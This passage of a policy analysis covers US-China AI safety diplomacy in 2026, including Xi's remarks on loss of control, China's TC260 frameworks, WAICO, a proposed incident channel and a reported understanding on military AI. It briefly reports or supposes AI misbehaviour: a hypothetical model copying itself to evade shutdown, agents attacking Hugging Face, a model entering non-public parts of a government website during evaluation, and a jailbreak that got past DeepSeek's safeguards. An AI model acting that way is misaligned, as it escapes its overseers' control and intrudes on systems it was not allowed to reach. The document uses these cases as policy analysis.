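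That answer works for arguments about safety but not for secrets. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* notes that governments may have security reasons to hide how capable their AI is at offensive tasks, even though unofficial talks could help disclose dangerous abilities that developers did not intend. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) support official talks partly because Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses. One cautious way to begin is to discuss incidents that are already public, as Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested for the official dialogue in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

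### How critics use the contacts

American critics attack the people who go to such meetings as well as what they discuss. The tactic dates back to at least 1961, when the staff of a Senate internal security subcommittee published an analysis that treated the Pugwash conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda.

Kissinger was treated similarly when he visited Beijing in 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the State Department stressed he had gone on his own. The conservative site Townhall (2023) contrasted his warm welcome with Beijing's treatment of Biden's officials, and quoted the commentator Gordon Chang, who thought Xi's words suggested that Kissinger had advanced China's interests over America's. That criticism was about China in general. The clearest case involving AI is the Sanders event. Bessent objected to its foreign guests, and Fox News stressed their links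 to the Chinese government.

The three Americans who went to China in April 2026 seem to have expected this criticism. They wrote that working together on shared risks "is not a concession," and that staying away would only leave Americans out while others wrote the rules. Their backgrounds also make them awkward to criticize. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall was the first head of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

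## Does China's government see the same danger?

Chinese scientists can be alarmed about AI without their government agreeing. President Xi Jinping now talks in public about losing control of AI, and China's main AI standards committee has suggested ways to prevent that. But China's binding rules mostly govern what chatbots may say, and the state is pressing the whole economy to adopt AI quickly.

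### What Xi has said

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first time attending in person. He said in the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research organization, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had given the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, a similar warning about future technologies in general.

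He had already called for keeping AI under human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles he announced in October 2023.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed that Xi mentioned the risks of AI prominently. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it only briefly. She explains in the DigiChina forum that when Chinese models lagged, officials considered their dangers distant. Now that the models are close to the best American ones, Beijing has more reason to join international discussions of safety. If she is right, Chinese concern may grow as Chinese AI improves, because the government will have to worry about accidents involving its own powerful systems.

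In the same part of the speech, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials often use that phrase to criticize American limits on chip exports.

### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." An official who says that AI must be *anquan* may mean that it should not escape human control, that hackers should not be able to break into it, or that it should not spread ideas that threaten the party's rule. Arcesati notes that "controllable," another standard term, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

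Suppose a chatbot explains to Chinese factory workers how to organize a strike. A Chinese regulator could call it unsafe, but it did what its users asked, so nobody has lost control of it in the sense American AI researchers mean. Now suppose another model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests while secretly copying itself to a server where its developer can't shut it down. It would pass a political test even though its developer had lost control of it.

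Even "human control" can mean more than being able to stop a machine. The day before Xi's speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay whose idea of human control, in Arcesati's reading, also included preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. She thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as international AI safety researchers.

But the political and technical meanings overlap. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that one of the party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control." A party that wants to control so much of Chinese life has a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody can control. The shared-threat argument needs only self-interest, because it does not depend on either government caring about the other's people.

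### Guidance and binding rules

In September 2024, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published its first safety framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework includes the possibility that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. It also makes the innovative development of AI a priority. A month earlier, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) had found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition.

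The committee's second version, published in September 2025, pays more attention to catastrophic risks. It covers the risk of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. An appendix lists principles, the first of which concerns loss of control. The document also recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

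The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese. Officials released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and experts from Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. That counts against the idea that Beijing mentions loss of control only to impress foreigners, although both versions came with an official English translation.

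China wrote the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 for foreign governments. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and that point calls for risk assessments, testing, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. Most of the others cover topics such as data, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang complained that chips were scarce and feared that a handful of governments and firms would keep AI to themselves as an "exclusive game," according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*.

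Companies' legal obligations mostly concern content. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values," and those that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. TC260's technical requirements for that assessment, issued in 2024, list 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and theft of trade secrets, but not AI systems that resist correction. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

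TC260's guidance could still lead to binding rules on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer note that China has already turned part of the first framework into standards for labeling AI-generated content, and they expect it to turn frameworks into standards much faster than the United States does. But the internet regulator has not hurried to issue new binding laws on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In July 2026 Lu still described the requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems beneath chatbots and agents, as modest.

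### Two accounts of the September summit

On 24 September 2026, Xi stood beside Donald Trump at the White House and said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI development "always under human control," as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Roytburg thought the remark echoed warnings given to the UN Security Council the day before. But Xi probably did not borrow the words from those warnings, because he had used almost the same ones in Shanghai two months earlier.

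Xi told Trump in their private talks that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control," according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other," which sounds like a complaint about chip controls, though the ministry's summary of his remarks on AI does not mention chips.

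According to the Chinese account, Trump agreed, saying that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Hours earlier he had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," and that China wanted the same. The White House had not published its own account of the conversation by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*), so the evidence for the more cooperative remark relies on Beijing's account.

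The two governments' lists of results are much closer. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their sentences on AI together. Both governments announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The only notable differences are the name for the technology and the timing of another exchange, which the Americans promise "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

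Neither government mentioned human control when describing the dialogue and the channel. Xi's words therefore remained a Chinese statement, unlike the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides also did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

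### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li proposed a new international body for AI at the 2025 conference in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair." UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

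Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that monitors Chinese standards on Europe's behalf, lists the 37 members. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Vietnam, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. A center linked to the Chinese government estimates that nearly half the world's people live in member countries. UN population figures suggest the share is about 40%, and well over a third of those people live in China.

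A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. The organization has three priorities: building AI skills and access in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The founding agreement mentions reducing risks, but preventing a loss of control over AI is not one of the priorities. The United States is not a member, so WAICO could not set limits on the most advanced American systems.

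WAICO is better evidence that China wants influence than that it fears runaway AI. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO gives Beijing a way to compete with Washington over global rules and to steer developing countries toward Chinese technology. Xi made the offer more attractive by promising 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China's government could want influence and also worry about AI. Many of WAICO's members have good reasons of their own to join, since few can afford to build a leading model and they may not want to depend on a handful of American companies.

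### How China and its companies behave

Some Chinese institutions test for the dangers that worry Western researchers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported on tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including deception, self-replication and the ability to help make biological weapons. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines," but today's models are far more capable. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the launch as a pivotal moment but identifies substantial obstacles within China.

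The record of Chinese companies is weaker. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In September 2025, a US Commerce Department center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center belongs to a rival government, and the result concerns misuse more than loss of control. Still, a gap that large suggests that DeepSeek had put much less work into safeguards.

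Many leading Chinese developers also release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and a user with modest skills can often train the safeguards out of it. The one-click shutdown that TC260 recommends for emergencies would not stop a copy running on someone else's computer. TC260 acknowledges in its second framework that open models could help criminals. Its proposed remedy, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, is stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

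Beijing has commercial reasons to tolerate this. Schaefer thinks open models give China a rare chance to make the world depend on its technology, because there are few cheap American alternatives. But tolerating open models does not prove that Beijing is indifferent to the danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants more open American models, ABC News reported, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

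The Chinese government also wants AI to be widely used. Under the AI Plus plan of August 2025, China aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice." Spreading existing AI through factories and hospitals is different from racing to build superintelligence, but it makes any later pause harder.

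The Chinese public seems comfortable with AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about everyday products, so someone who likes a translation app could agree and still fear superintelligence. The survey suggests that Beijing faces less public pressure than Washington to slow AI down, but it doesn't measure how many Chinese people fear losing control of AI.

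### Is Beijing sincere?

People who think China shares the concern can point to what its officials tell each other. Xi raised the danger of losing control of AI with the Politburo before he raised it publicly, and a committee under the internet regulator included it in guidance for Chinese developers. The party also has an obvious reason to be sincere, because it would lose its power if AI took over. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, ABC News reported.

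Skeptics answer that Beijing gives up nothing by talking about safety and may get chips in return. Xi and Li both combined calls for cooperation with complaints about American restrictions. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls, partly because of economic trouble at home. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the AI dialogue to lean toward trade and export controls, even though losing control of AI was reportedly among the risks the two governments might discuss.

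Talking about AI safety can also win China support from other countries. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of openness and inclusion with an American one of export controls. The comparison makes China look responsible without its having to slow down any of its laboratories.

Both readings can be true. Amodei asks for both tight chip controls and cooperation with China, and few Americans conclude that he doesn't fear AI. Xi may likewise believe that AI is dangerous and see that saying so helps him. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials recognize loss of control as a possible danger, but much weaker evidence that they consider it likely or severe enough to justify giving anything up. In the race model described earlier, a government's choice depends on that judgment.

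China's behavior in safety talks that exclude chip controls would be more informative. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to discuss technical dangers but not export controls. The skeptics' case would be weaker if China kept sending technical experts to such talks after Washington tightened its chip controls, and stronger if China walked out, as it did from arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan. Even then, a government that feared AI might walk out because it expected Washington to give in.

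China's treatment of its own companies would be a better test. Schaefer expects more testing of what models can do before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, but it matters what the testers look for. If regulators held back a popular model because it had deceived its developers or tried to copy itself, they would be accepting lost sales to prevent a loss of control. Blocking it for criticizing the party would show only that they still enforced the existing censorship rules.

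Restrictions on open models would need the same scrutiny. Arcesati mentions press reports that China may limit access to some of them, but she can't tell whether officials are worried about dangerous behavior or about foreigners obtaining Chinese technology. Withholding a model's weights from Chinese and foreign users alike would suggest concern about safety, while withholding them only from foreigners would look more like an export control.

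The strongest evidence of China's sincerity might be a report, made through the incident channel, of an accident in a Chinese laboratory that the United States had not already discovered. The public might never hear about such a report, so American officials could learn that China was sincere long before anyone else did.

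## How has the Trump administration handled AI risk with China?

Donald Trump has publicly rejected international control of AI, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has negotiated with Beijing over warnings about AI accidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent says they also agreed that people should be involved in major military decisions. The two governments have announced nothing that would limit the AI either country builds.

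### Beijing in May

Bessent said during the Beijing summit that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead."

This explanation presents talks with China as a benefit of winning the race, which is easier for a Republican official to defend than giving up the race. Anthropic has argued something similar. But the same reasoning suggests Washington should stop talking if China catches up. In the race model described earlier, a leader is most tempted to cut corners when its rival is close behind, so talks would be most useful then.

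The summit produced a plan for a protocol but no text. In July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China wanted to carry out the two presidents' consensus on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). By the end of the month, the two governments were quarreling over trade again. A source familiar with the talks complained in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) that Chinese measures were creating new risks for American firms.

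### New York and Washington in September

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described the idea as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency."

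Bessent was more specific about the dangers in an interview with CNBC. He wanted the two sides to agree on the major risks, and he mentioned AI agents that get out of control and attackers who do not work for any government, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Both threaten the United States and China. He did not mention how each country might use AI against the other, which is harder for rivals to discuss and matters more to many American voters and officials.

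A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the New York meeting between Bessent and He was the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Some reports called it the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but Biden's officials had already discussed AI with a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024.

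The Geneva talks had no second round, but the New York talks were part of the eighth round of a trade negotiation that both governments had strong reasons to continue. This gave the two governments frequent meetings at which to discuss AI, but a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt work on AI accidents.

Trump and Xi approved Bessent's idea that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that China's State Council published its matching text the next day. The governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits," which commits them only to talking. They also agreed to establish the channel, which did not exist yet. Both texts referred to the "next" exchange, so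 New York apparently counted as the first.

The White House claimed that China had adopted the name "super intelligence", but when a reporter asked about the name, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation when American officials describe what Xi has accepted.

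Another reporter suggested that China had accepted an American approach, since the new arrangement covered safety and warnings but not the ethical rules and broader governance that Beijing usually wants. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, repeated in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制：愿同美方保持沟通交流* (2026) that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and said China was willing to keep talking to Washington through an intergovernmental dialogue. He did not say that China had changed its position.

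The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

### Trump's public position

Trump sounded much less interested in AI safety than his negotiators. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology where it was and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

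Trump's objection to international control of AI is compatible with a telephone line for warnings, which wouldn't control AI. The United States and China would run the line themselves, without the UN. Trump's remark about the Justice Department suggests that he would rather prosecute companies after they cause harm than regulate them beforehand. Bessent holds a similar view. He told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. On this view, companies are responsible for preventing accidents, and governments have to tell each other when one happens anyway.

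Leaving AI "exactly where it is" is harder to reconcile with Bessent's later plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. Governments that compare safety tests will eventually have to decide whether companies must pass them. Reuters reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Because of this mismatch, Chinese officials and Republicans deciding whether it is safe to support the talks have to guess whether a promise from Bessent would hold after an angry post from the president. Bessent has tried to reassure both groups by saying that he began the dialogue on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Trump's hostility to global rules may also help, since it would be hard to accuse him of handing American AI to an international regulator.

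### Bessent's version of the message

Bessent made his fullest case for the dialogue in New York on 10 November, at the National Committee on US-China Relations' 60th anniversary dinner. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command." He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, because "our interests will not always coincide."

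Like Dario Amodei, Bessent calls for both rivalry and cooperation. The main difference is that Amodei wants AI companies to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that Bessent's dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. It therefore avoids the request most likely to alarm people who want the United States to win the AI race.

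His emphasis on misunderstanding also lets him reach people who doubt that AI could threaten humanity. If an American company's AI agents malfunctioned and shut down a hospital network in Chongqing, Chinese commanders might think the Pentagon had attacked them and retaliate. Listeners can worry about this without believing that AI will ever outwit its makers, as long as they accept that software fails and that governments sometimes misread each other.

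Bessent also described cooperation as something a strong country does. He wanted to show that the two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership." Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Americans to see Chinese scientists as partners, but Bessent's listeners could still see China as a rival and support a warning system, much as Americans who detested the Soviet Union could support a hotline to Moscow.

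Bessent's proposal also makes sense even for two governments that race because they think catastrophe is unlikely. Neither wants a war by mistake, so both would gain from a call explaining that an attack was an accident. Bessent therefore doesn't have to convince Washington or Beijing that catastrophe is likely. But a call after an accident doesn't reduce the pressure to cut corners beforehand, so anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would find the proposal inadequate.

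In April, Bessent scolded Sanders for inviting foreign experts to discuss AI safety. By November, Bessent was promoting a dialogue with China himself, at an anniversary dinner for a group devoted to US–China relations where the Chinese ambassador also spoke. He may have objected less to talking with Chinese people than to Sanders's goal of restraining American companies, which Bessent does not share. The dinner was also a friendly setting, so the audience's reaction would be weak evidence of how Republicans who distrust China would receive the message.

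### What the incident channel still lacks

Whether the incident channel worked would depend on who staffed it, which incidents the two governments reported and what happened after a warning. A week after the speech, the governments still had not publicly announced any of these details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

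If AI agents being tested at an American company escaped at night and began hijacking computers at a Chinese port, the company would first have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China.

An incident in June 2026 shows how hard that decision could be. During training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If the website had been Chinese, an American official could have called the incident trivial because nobody was hurt, or serious because an American AI system had broken into a foreign government's computers.

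A high threshold for reporting accidents would protect more secrets and prevent a flood of minor reports, but the two governments might then use the channel for the first time in the middle of a crisis. If they reported small accidents too, their officials could practice using it, and each side could learn whether the other's reports were honest.

Once Washington decided to send a warning, someone would have to deliver it and someone in Beijing would have to answer. The Treasury led the negotiations, but it is not the obvious agency to handle a hijacked port. Even with a direct line, Chinese officials might not take the call. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

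Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries share neither criteria for reporting an incident nor an understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The experts who met in Thailand in 2024 had the same worry about AI weapons. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could also use the channel to claim it was a malfunction.

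A warning would be more believable if it helped the other side stop the damage. For example, the American company could identify the computers its agents were using and explain how to block them. But this might also show Chinese officials how the agents had broken in.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled some comparable questions in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Nuclear detonations are easier to define than AI incidents, but Washington and Beijing could begin with a few clear cases, such as an AI system that breaks into the other country's power grid without orders.

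### Chip controls alongside the talks

American export controls limit which AI chips companies can sell to China. Greer said controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the New York talks, although Beijing most wanted to reopen them. Keeping the subjects apart meant Washington did not have to offer better chips in return for a warning system, but it also gave China little of what it wanted from discussing AI.

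The administration tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them in a third country and use them over the internet. An export ban does not stop this because the chips never enter China. Bessent said afterward that the administration had curtailed such remote access.

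With a license, China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, but nothing more advanced. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the restrictions on renting may matter more to Chinese developers than the permission to buy H200s.

Bessent defends the controls and the dialogue together. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview, he praised Trump and Xi for agreeing about military AI. He can therefore present China as both a partner against one danger and a source of another.

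Two days after Bessent's speech, the state-run China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. American officials could answer that they want to prevent accidents without strengthening a rival, and that these goals are compatible. But Beijing may suspect, as with Amodei's plan, that it is being asked to stay behind the United States.

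The new restrictions were a small version of the test described earlier of whether China would keep talking about AI after the United States tightened its controls. Xi still met Trump and again called for human control of AI. He had other reasons to meet, since he was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum and wanted progress on trade.

### Shenzhen in November

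Trump and Xi met on 19 November and displayed their friendship by holding hands and hugging briefly, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. A longer Chinese-language account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Trump listed super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. It keeps Trump's term, "super intelligence," when paraphrasing him but uses "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries.

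BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on AI safety. Neither Xinhua account mentions minimum guardrails, so the claim needs better evidence.

#### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent announced the most important result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

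These versions differ in scope. Some warships have defensive guns that can be set to fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule that people must be involved in any military decision could forbid this, depending on whether switching the gun on counts as involvement. A rule covering only major operations would allow it, but would forbid an AI system from starting a blockade of Taiwan or a large missile strike on its own.

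Either version would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two armed forces are more likely to use autonomous systems in conventional weapons, so a promise about those would restrict more of what they want to do. But "involved" is a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised. An officer who pressed a button because a computer prompted him to would be involved, even if he had no time to think.

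Both Xinhua accounts include Xi's general remark about human control, but neither mentions military decisions, so neither confirms Bessent's version. No White House text confirming the understanding appears to be public. Bessent's account is plausible, because China had already accepted the nuclear principle and nothing in Xi's reported remarks contradicts the broader one. But the White House had already described China as adopting the term "super intelligence" when Beijing said only that it respected the term. Until China confirms the military understanding, it is safer to call it Bessent's account of a private conversation than a joint commitment.

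Even if both presidents made the promise, neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The action plan would be a natural place to record the promise and define "major military action."

#### The promised exchange and the next summit

It is unclear whether the two governments held the November exchange they promised in September. Bessent, who had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, traveled to China for the summit, and He Lifeng sat in on Xi's meeting with Trump, so the two men who led the New York talks had an opportunity to continue them. But two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, and Xinhua's accounts do not mention a dialogue session. The presidents discussed AI before the end of November, which may be enough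 for both governments to say they kept their promise, but it would not show that their experts had compared safety tests or agreed on what to report.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reports that they left trade issues for that meeting, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of the tariff truce. They have no comparable public agenda for AI, though a joint text on military decisions or an announcement that the incident channel is open would fill two gaps.

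## How have members of Congress and party leaders responded?

When Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, members of both parties in Congress criticized the welcome he received. The Republican critics mostly objected to things other than the AI talks. Many Democrats wanted a more ambitious AI agreement than Trump was seeking, and some also accused Trump of giving China too much. So a politician's party is a poor guide to their views on working with Beijing on AI. Whether they fear AI and whether they think China would keep a deal are better guides.

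### Republicans who want to win the race

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who now chairs the Commerce Committee, used the race framing at a 2016 hearing. He warned that losing the lead in AI to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security," according to Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. By January 2026, so many politicians were talking this way that Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was tired of it. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said at a hearing, and he asked what strategies they had.

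Republicans use the AI race with China to argue for different policies. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky said the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited the race while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Mollenkamp that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Someone could agree with Barr on coal and Guthrie on refineries and still want a direct line to Beijing for handling AI accidents.

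David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025 that the country "must win the AI race." A bill from Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas would require advanced chips to carry location trackers, so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them to China. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supports a similar bill and called it "nonsensical" to give China "any capability, any inroad, any advantage." He was talking about chips, but if applied to safety work, his standard would forbid sharing a good test for dangerous abilities, because the test would help Chinese developers too.

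Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is one of Beijing's harshest critics in Congress, yet he supported Trump's trip to Asia in November. In interview excerpts that his committee published as *ICYMI* (2026), he said it was "in everyone's interest" to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons, and that talks were worthwhile even though he expected no agreements. This is the shared-threat argument applied to a danger he already believes in, but he discussed AI there only in connection with chips and spying.

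### Republicans who fear AI

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants the federal government to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill in September. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

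Hawley also wrote one of the strictest proposals against working with China. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which he introduced in January 2025 and Congress has not passed, would ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI and joint AI research with Chinese institutions. Read literally, the bill could stop an American laboratory from studying AI safety with Tsinghua University.

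Other Republicans have joined Democrats on bills that would regulate American companies. A bill from Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu of California would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate. Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts have a broader bill, the Frontier Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation."

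A Republican can vote for a kill switch without trusting China, since the law would apply in the United States. But opponents will ask why American companies should accept limits that Chinese companies escape. One answer is to negotiate similar limits with Beijing. Another is to hold China back by denying it chips and research partners, which is closer to what Hawley has proposed. Republicans who fear AI could support either approach.

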